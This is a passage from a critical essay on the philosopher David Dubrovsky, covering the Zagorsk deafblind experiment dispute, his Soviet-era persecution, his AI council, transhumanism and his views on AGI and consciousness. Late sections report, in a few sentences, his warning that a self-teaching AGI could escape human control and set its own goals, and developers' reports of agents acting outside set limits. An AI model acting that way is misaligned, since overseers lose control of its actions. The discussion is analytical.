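In the 1970s, Ilyenkov's side found evidence that seemed decisive. A boarding school for deafblind children in Zagorsk, near Moscow, used methods that Soviet specialists had been developing since the 1920s. Four of its former pupils, Sergei Sirotkin, Natalia Korneeva, Alexander Suvorov and Yuri Lerner, graduated in psychology from Moscow University. Ilyenkov had taken a leading part in the project, and in 1977 he summarized its results in *Kommunist*, the journal of the party's Central Committee.

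Ilyenkov wrote there that a deafblind child may grow in size without any mental development, and that at the start there is "no psyche at all", so teachers have to create one. He said that without their special education these four would have lived without consciousness, will, thought or speech. The Soviet press celebrated the project as proof of the Marxist theory of personality. Heredity seemed not to matter if a teacher could create a mind from nothing.

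According to Dubrovsky, Ilyenkov insisted that all four had been deaf and blind from birth. The passages Dubrovsky quotes from the 1977 article do not contain that phrase, but the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin used it in 1980 when he cited the experiment to support his own views. Even without the phrase, Ilyenkov's claim fails if the four could speak before they became deafblind.

Dubrovsky says that they could. In the conversation with Reznik, he says they lost their sight and hearing at seven, nine and eleven. He gives only three ages for four people, doesn't say whose they are, and each person may have lost the two senses at different times. Nobody else confirms the ages, so they are best treated as approximate. He adds that Lerner arrived in Zagorsk at seventeen and had finished the third year of an ordinary school. Two of the four still had some hearing and the other two some sight. Suvorov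 and Lerner travelled around Moscow alone by public transport, and he says that Ilyenkov was angry about this and forbade it.

At first Dubrovsky had believed in the experiment, with some doubts. He changed his mind when one of the students' teachers approached him. She worked at the Institute of Defectology, which studied the education of disabled children, and she helped him see its records. She asked him not to name her, and he never has.

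Sirotkin is a better witness, since he was one of the four. In the late 1980s, Dubrovsky organised a conference on deafblindness, where Sirotkin gave the main paper with the philosopher E. K. Shakenova. Sirotkin said that Ilyenkov had "consciously concealed certain facts" and that the two of them had seriously clashed over it. Ilyenkov had treated deafblind people as a blank slate for an all-powerful teacher to write on. Sirotkin accepted that Ilyenkov meant well, but said that a "holy lie" turns into a real one and harms deafblind people. According to the self-report, he also said that Ilyenkov had pressed the students to hide their real abilities.

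Dubrovsky organised the conference and selected these quotations, but he gives page numbers, so readers can check them against the proceedings, which were published in 1989 and again in 2018. Sirotkin was on the editorial board of the second edition. The director of the Institute of Defectology, Vladimir Lubovsky, told the conference that his institute supported Sirotkin and Shakenova. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the four did not start from nothing and that Ilyenkov knew it.

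Dubrovsky goes further and says the facts refuted Ilyenkov's theory, but they only removed its best evidence. The fact that a child could speak before going deaf shows nothing about the role of genes. The experiment would not have settled the matter even if all four had been deafblind from birth, because they would still have needed an inherited capacity to learn.

Ilyenkov still has defenders. Andrei Maidansky, a philosopher in Belgorod, argued in 2019 that the critics had moved a scientific debate onto ethical ground and did not understand the role of abstraction in theory. His argument has some merit, because a theory of how the mind develops can describe a pure case that no real child fits exactly. But Ilyenkov presented four real people as the pure case, so their histories matter. Maidansky also wrote that the conference volume oozed venom and scientific illiteracy. Dubrovsky replied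 with remarks about Maidansky's complexes and limited intellect.

At a 2016 conference of Ilyenkov's followers, one speaker called Ilyenkov's victory over Dubrovsky "unconditional" and cited Zagorsk as evidence. Another critic, Plekhanov, gave a fuller and often fair account of the dispute in 2007, but he also linked Dubrovsky's ideas to the psychics and astrologers who flourished during perestroika, although Dubrovsky had founded the group that held the deafblindness conference in order to fight pseudoscience. The group's first conference was directed against a television healer.

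### The attack in *Kommunist*

Dubrovsky began to call the Zagorsk results a falsification when people asked about them at his lectures. The party committee of Moscow University summoned him and showed him an anonymous letter accusing him of slandering a great Soviet achievement. Under it he noticed a covering note from *Kommunist* recommending "serious reflections and conclusions" about him. He wrote back that Soviet science did not need falsifications and that he would expose this one wherever he could. He later admitted that he should have been calmer.

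About two months later, in issue 11 of 1980, *Kommunist* published Dubinin's article against people who "biologised" social life. Its main targets included the well-known geneticists Boris Astaurov and Vladimir Efroimson. In one passage, Dubinin accused Dubrovsky of sophistry, of ignoring the basics of historical materialism and of "open revision" of the Marxist-Leninist view of consciousness. He also called Dubrovsky's hope of decoding thoughts from brain activity ideologically alien. In his memoirs, Dubrovsky misdates the article to 1981.

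Dubrovsky says that the journal's staff wrote the passage about him and that Dubinin agreed to include it. He names Lev Naumenko, a deputy editor and close friend of Ilyenkov, as the likely author. Klimova also names Naumenko, but her article is based on an interview with Dubrovsky, so it may not be independent confirmation. In 2024 Dubrovsky wrote that Ilyenkov was probably not personally involved. Ilyenkov could not have been, because he died the year before the passage was published.

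The lines Dubrovsky quotes about himself do not mention Zagorsk. He infers from the sequence of events that the attack was revenge for his lectures, and the note from *Kommunist* makes this likely.

After the Central Committee's journal called him a revisionist, Dubrovsky could expect to lose his job as a professor of philosophy, and he considered going back to work as a lathe operator. Gott, the editor of *Filosofskie Nauki*, went to a secretary of the Central Committee who knew him well, and the authorities let the matter drop. Gott had once headed the science and culture department of the Ukrainian Central Committee, and several of the country's leaders had worked with or under him.

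Dubrovsky kept his posts at the university and the journal. But he says that for years many philosophers avoided him and his work once they heard the words "subjective reality" or "decoding". The accusation was still recent when Mysl held back *The Problem of the Ideal* from 1980 to 1983, and it would have given an editor who had read *Kommunist* another reason to wait, besides the missing quotations.

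### The refused journeys

Dubrovsky was also one of the Soviet academics who could not travel abroad. The World Congress of Philosophy in Düsseldorf invited him to be the main speaker in its section on consciousness and the brain, and the organisers printed a summary of his paper, but the Soviet authorities did not let him go. In the self-report he dates this to 1976, but the congress met in 1978.

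The mistake matters because Düsseldorf led to the Hungarian invitation. After several months of letters, the neurophysiologist Szentágothai asked Moscow University to send Dubrovsky to the symposium on his theory. The university delayed the paperwork for five months without openly refusing, and Szentágothai postponed the meeting three times before the plan collapsed. Dubrovsky calls this the most hurtful thing the university ever did to him.

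Dubrovsky dates the symposium to 1978, but if the congress met late that summer and months of letters followed, the symposium must have been planned for 1979 at the earliest. In the conversation with Reznik, he describes the refusal as a consequence of the *Kommunist* article, which would put it after the middle of 1980. In the self-report, he tells the story before discussing the article and does not connect the two. He also calls Roger Sperry, one of the invited guests, a Nobel laureate. Sperry won the prize in 1981, but Dubrovsky may be using the title in hindsight.

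The Hungarian refusal could therefore have come before or after the attack in *Kommunist*. The Düsseldorf refusal certainly came before it, so Dubrovsky had lost the right to travel at least two years before the journal called him a revisionist.

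## The move to artificial intelligence and transhumanism

Dubrovsky was interested in machines from the time he first developed his theory. The subtitle of his 1971 book mentions cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The Academy's council on cybernetics, chaired by Aksel Berg, recommended the book, and Dubrovsky says in the 2019 conversation with Reznik that he owed Berg a great deal. Two of the council's sections also endorsed the book. Vasily Parin ran the one on biological and medical cybernetics, and Boris Biryukov ran the one on the philosophy of cybernetics. They were natural allies for Dubrovsky because he treated thoughts as information.

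### The council on artificial intelligence

In 2004 Dubrovsky and Andrei Alekseev organised a first youth conference on the philosophy of artificial intelligence. A year later Dubrovsky and the philosopher Vladislav Lektorsky held the first national conference on the subject, which drew about 300 people. That conference led the Academy of Sciences to set up a Scientific Council on the Methodology of Artificial Intelligence in March 2005, headed by Valery Makarov, director of the Central Economic Mathematical Institute. Dubrovsky says his work on the council required him to study AI seriously.

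The council's members came from 12 of the Academy's institutes and included neurophysiologists, linguists and psychologists as well as mathematicians and computer scientists. By 2019 the council had 16 regional branches and 15 sections on particular topics. Its youth section had held 11 conferences and published 16 volumes of papers. Dubrovsky and Lektorsky chaired its meetings and a monthly seminar.

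They did all this work unpaid. Dubrovsky calls the council the only body of its kind in Russia, and complains that neither the Academy's Presidium nor the state gave it any support. The state later funded his own AI papers of 2021 and 2022 through the Russian Science Foundation and the science ministry. Sergeev calls the council a scientific centre for the field, but neither he nor Dubrovsky names an AI system or method that came out of it.

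### Changing human nature

In the same years Dubrovsky became convinced that civilisation is heading for destruction, and by 2019 this was the central subject of his research. His argument starts from the claim that people have always put far more effort into understanding and changing the world around them than into understanding and changing themselves, which he calls a fundamental asymmetry. He says humans inherited this asymmetry from animals and that history has made it worse.

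The asymmetry is dangerous because what people do to the world depends on what they think they want. They often don't know what they are doing, and when they know it is harmful they often can't stop. Better technology gives them more power to act on the same badly understood wishes. Dubrovsky describes the result as a paranoid circle, in which society produces more in order to consume more in order to produce more.

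He cites two public warnings by scientists as evidence of the crisis. About 1,700 signed the first in 1992, and more than 15,000 from 184 countries signed the second in 2017. He began asking audiences of philosophers whether they had read the second. One person in an audience of several dozen raised a hand, and nobody in two other audiences had heard of it.

Dubrovsky thinks the global crisis of civilization is rooted in human nature, and he blames boundless consumerism, aggression towards other people and excessive self-will. In *The Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Global Crisis of Earthly Civilization* (Dubrovsky, 2022), he argues that these traits must have a biological basis because they appear in every people, period and social system. He is struck by how familiar the people seem in Theophrastus's *Characters*, a Greek book of sketches of human types from the fourth century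 BC.

Dubrovsky thinks that people themselves have to change if these faults are to be cured. Ilyenkov held that society forms the whole personality, which would mean that a better society was enough. Dubrovsky puts his hope in NBICS, the combined development of nano-, bio-, information, cognitive and socio-humanitarian technologies. These could alter people's bodies and abilities, which would change their needs and, in turn, society. This makes him a transhumanist, someone who believes that human beings can and should use technology to change their own nature.

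The weakest step in Dubrovsky's argument is from the claim that everyone shares certain traits to the claim that only changing those traits can end the crisis. In the same article he complains that the rich Western countries consume immeasurably more than the rest. If human nature is the same everywhere, it cannot explain that difference, so something else must strongly affect how much people consume, and it may be easier to change. His remedy is also open to the objection that people who understand themselves as badly as he says are poorly placed to decide which of their traits to remove.

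By 2022 Dubrovsky had added a political condition. In an article published that year, he calls the "monopolar" world order led by the United States the main factor deepening the crisis, and says it has to end before technology can change people for the better. He does not mention Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began the same year. On his account the monopolar order exploits consumerism and aggression, but its fall would not remove them, and he doesn't explain why the next order would exploit them less.

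Dubrovsky told Reznik that these claims were "extremely weakly grounded" and bordered on fantasy, but that he was concentrating his efforts on them anyway.

### Cybernetic immortality and Russia 2045

The most ambitious change Dubrovsky has defended is "cybernetic immortality", the transfer of a person's mind to a non-biological carrier. In the essay *Cybernetic Immortality: Fantasy or Scientific Problem?* he calls it a scientific problem, roughly comparable to space flight when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky raised it around 1900. He lists Ray Kurzweil and Valentin Turchin among the idea's supporters, and suggests that many scientists reject it because they are timid and depend on their superiors' opinion.

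He bases his case on the invariance principle and on isofunctionalism, the idea that different materials can perform the same functions. In the English extract quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Considering Cybernetic Immortality*, he says that this "fully applies to mental functions". If a mind is information and its functions can run on something other than neurons, it could survive the death of the brain.

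This shows at most that his theory does not rule out the transfer. Dubrovsky has no way to work out what it would take to move a mind, whereas engineers could use Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation to calculate how much fuel they needed to reach a given speed.

Dmitry Itskov, a rich Russian technology entrepreneur who led the Russia 2045 movement, backed the idea. Dillow (2013) reported in *How would you like to invest in immortality* that Itskov, then 32, was about to launch a company to fund research on the brain and consciousness, with the goal of moving human minds into robots. Early investors would get first access to the technology, which he expected to mature in the 2040s. In his article *Sociocultural aspects of discussions about a cybernetic substratum*, Itskov presented the project as feasible for modern science and compatible with the basic values of all cultures.

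Dubrovsky gave the movement intellectual support. In 2013 he edited *Global Future 2045*, a collection on NBICS and "transhumanist evolution". According to Sergeev, it was published as part of the work of the movement's scientific council. The movement's website also carried his immortality essay in English. These publications do not show that he endorsed Itskov's dates or was involved with the company.

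The best-known objection to such a transfer is that a copy of a person may not be that person. Dolinina raises this question in the title of a conference paper, *Who Will Be Resurrected in the Cybernetic Avatar?* The invariance principle makes the problem worse, because two machines could presumably carry the same mind, just as two newspapers can print the same weather forecast, and each would claim to be the original. If the original person is still alive, it is hard to see how either machine would save him from dying.

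Dubrovsky's account of experience offers a partial reply. He says that a person under general anaesthetic does not exist for himself, yet we don't doubt that the same person wakes up, so a gap in experience need not end a life. But the patient wakes in the same brain, and nobody else wakes up with his memories. Replacing the brain gradually would avoid creating two people who could each claim to be the original. Dubrovsky expects people to develop a "hybrid intelligence" combining natural and artificial parts, and this may be a more promising route than copying.

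Even a gradual transfer might preserve everything about a man except experience, leaving a machine that remembers his childhood and talks like him but feels nothing. Dubrovsky can rule this out only if he is correct that experience accompanies the right organisation of information, a claim his critics dispute.

Cybernetic immortality is also hard to reconcile with his plan to save civilisation. A faithful copy of a greedy and aggressive man would be greedy and aggressive too, possibly for ever. Engineers could improve the copy's character, but each improvement would weaken the claim that the original man had survived.

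Other critics doubt that anyone should want the result. Yanes-Fernandez (2019), in *David I. Dubrovsky and Merab Mamardashvili*, compares Dubrovsky's "cyber-superman" with the ideal of Mamardashvili, a Georgian philosopher who looked for human fulfilment in joining the Graeco-Roman and Judeo-Christian traditions. Yanes-Fernandez argues that the two ideals are essentially incompatible and that merging mind and machine turns personhood into "cyborghood". Ilya Demin (2014) asks in a title whether cybernetic immortality would take away our biology or our humanity. Working technology would not settle this dispute, because it is about what is valuable in a human life. The dispute continues in Russia, where Gubanov and Cheremnykh (2024), in *Transhumanism on the Possibility of Real Immortality*, defend the prospect against "bioconservative" critics.

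Itskov's timetable is harder to defend than the principle. One of the most impressive decoding results Dubrovsky cites in 2022 is a system that turned signals from about 250 points on the cortex into text with about 3% of words wrong, but the participants were reading aloud from a set of only 30 to 50 sentences. A whole mind includes memories the person isn't currently thinking of, and on Dubrovsky's own theory many of its codes are unique to that person. In 2021 he wrote that we do not yet have technological access to the specific functions of natural thinking. Even on Fight Aging!, a blog about extending life, a reader commented under the extract that we don't understand conscious experience well enough to be confident.

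### Why AI researchers should study consciousness

Dubrovsky's later papers are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system whose range of functions approaches that of human intelligence. They were prompted by a research programme at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank and the largest in Russia. In *The Task of the Creation of Artificial General Intelligence and the Problem of Consciousness* (Dubrovsky, 2021), he credits the bank with the leading role in the country's AGI research. It had funded a research team and computers itself and convened expert councils. In discussions of the bank's AGI project, Dubrovsky argued with engineers who thought that bringing in consciousness would only cause confusion.

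Dubrovsky traces the engineers' attitude to Alan Turing, who proposed judging intelligence by what a machine does and left consciousness out. He says this method created the computer age but is too narrow for AGI. The only general intelligence we know is our own, and it is conscious. An engineer who ignores consciousness therefore forgets that his own mind has the abilities he is trying to build.

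A 2021 Russian book on AGI, with a preface by Sberbank's head, Herman Gref, makes the opposing case. It points out that computers beat people at chess and Go without any human-like inner life, so wider abilities may not need one either. But it also predicts that a general AI will examine its own thinking and have some picture of itself. Dubrovsky replies that the book takes these abilities from consciousness and describes them too vaguely for anyone to program.

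Dubrovsky says it is theoretically possible for AGI to use the functions of consciousness without subjective reality, if researchers can describe "operational analogues" of them. He does not claim that AGI has to be conscious, but he argues that its designers need a careful account of conscious thinking to know what to imitate.

One feature Dubrovsky wants artificial intelligence systems to imitate is the way an experience presents both an object and the person having it. When someone reaches for a cup and misses, they notice where the cup is and how their arm went wrong, and use each observation to correct the other. Dubrovsky says that robots of the time handled these functions separately, using sensors to track the world and other checks to find faults in the machine. He also contrasts human memory, which brings up what the context requires, with the standard computer design, which separates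 memory from calculation.

In *The Importance of Neuroscientific Research of Consciousness for the Development of General Artificial Intelligence* (Dubrovsky, 2022), Dubrovsky looks for models for AI in the brain. He is most interested in mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. He hopes that a robot with a similar mechanism could learn new skills by imitation. Neuroscientists disagree about how much these cells explain, and Dubrovsky does not propose a design based on them. He admits in the 2021 paper that he has only sketched the possibilities. He also wants future AI specialists to read poetry and great fiction, because he thinks Pushkin, Tolstoy and Chekhov tell us more about consciousness than anyone else.

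### Risk and human control

In the global crisis article, Dubrovsky warns that neural networks with trillions of parameters have become "black boxes" whose results even specialists cannot properly explain, which gives people less reason to trust them with medical or economic decisions. He thinks an AGI would be worse, because a system that teaches itself could easily escape human control, set its own goals and compete with people. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he adds that it would not need to be conscious to overtake us. He finds this conceivable, but considers it equally conceivable that nobody will manage to build such a system.

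*An Epistemological Analysis of the Social and Humanitarian Significance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (Dubrovsky, 2022) discusses how to control intelligent machines. Dubrovsky says engineers cannot give a machine one fixed ranking of values, because telling the truth may lead to someone's death, and soldiers may have a duty to risk their lives. But within a particular kind of work, one rule often overrides the rest, so he proposes classifying robots' activities and programming strict requirements and prohibitions for each.

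This could work for a robot that only delivers medicines in a hospital, but it is little help with AGI, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do. Dubrovsky sees the difficulty and says that robots that develop unforeseen functions need special study, but he leaves the general problem unsolved.

His caution about AI is also in tension with his support for competition. In the global crisis article, he calls on Russia to outpace its rivals in AGI, and a page later he warns that AGI may escape control. He does not consider whether a race makes that more likely or propose slowing down. In the paper on values, the discussion of safety ends with an appeal to strengthen Russia's national security, including through AI with military uses.

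### Language models

Large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of writing, became famous after these papers, with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Sergeev says the models unexpectedly revived scientists' interest in Dubrovsky's theory, but gives no examples. Dubrovsky returned to AGI in a 2023 article with the roboticist Albert Efimov and F. M. Matveev. They argued that a machine able to think and act like a human will inevitably be a product of varied interaction with the world, whether verbal or non-verbal, in physical or virtual surroundings.

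Alexandra Tanyushina (2024), in *General Artificial Intelligence, Information and Consciousness*, compares these ideas with work abroad. Efimov's term "techno-umwelt" means what a machine perceives of its surroundings and how. She finds it close to the "world model" of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an internal picture that lets a system predict the results of its actions. She also likens the 2023 article to proposals to train AI agents both in virtual worlds and in robots. These parallels do not show that anyone abroad used Dubrovsky's work.

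Tanyushina thinks the weakest part of his theory is information causation. She asks why an organism or an AGI would also need experience if information that never becomes conscious can already control behaviour. If such information cannot control behaviour, Dubrovsky has to explain how becoming conscious enables it to. She concludes that his theory does not yet establish whether advanced thinking requires experience. However, she overstates his view by presenting subjective reality as a necessary quality of AGI, since his 2021 paper allows for AGI without it.

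In 2021 Dubrovsky agreed with the Russian book that existing systems could handle only a limited set of tasks and could not work without a human operator. As of late 2026, that is no longer true of the best systems, which carry out long software and research tasks on their own. Their developers achieved this mainly by enlarging neural networks and training them further, with little help from the study of consciousness. This is strong evidence against his engineering claim that AI had to move beyond Turing's approach to make such progress.

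Dubrovsky could answer that the systems learned from text written by conscious people, and so acquired the structure of human thought without anyone describing it. He could also say that they are not yet fully general. The first reply is plausible, but he would have to abandon his practical advice to make it, since the engineers did not need the description he offered. The 2023 claim about interaction has held up better, partly because it is so broad that training on conversations or in simulated environments would satisfy it.

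He also hoped that Russia could catch up, because its rivals led mainly in "narrow" AI, while AGI would require new methods. But the leading American and Chinese developers used their existing methods to build much more general systems and kept their lead. His warnings have proved more accurate, since developers still cannot fully explain how their models reach their answers and have reported agents acting outside their set limits.

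None of this shows whether the systems feel anything. Dubrovsky holds that a non-biological system could have subjective reality, and also that a machine might surpass people without it, so a machine's success or failure at a task cannot count against either claim. Even a machine that talked exactly like a dead man would not settle the question.
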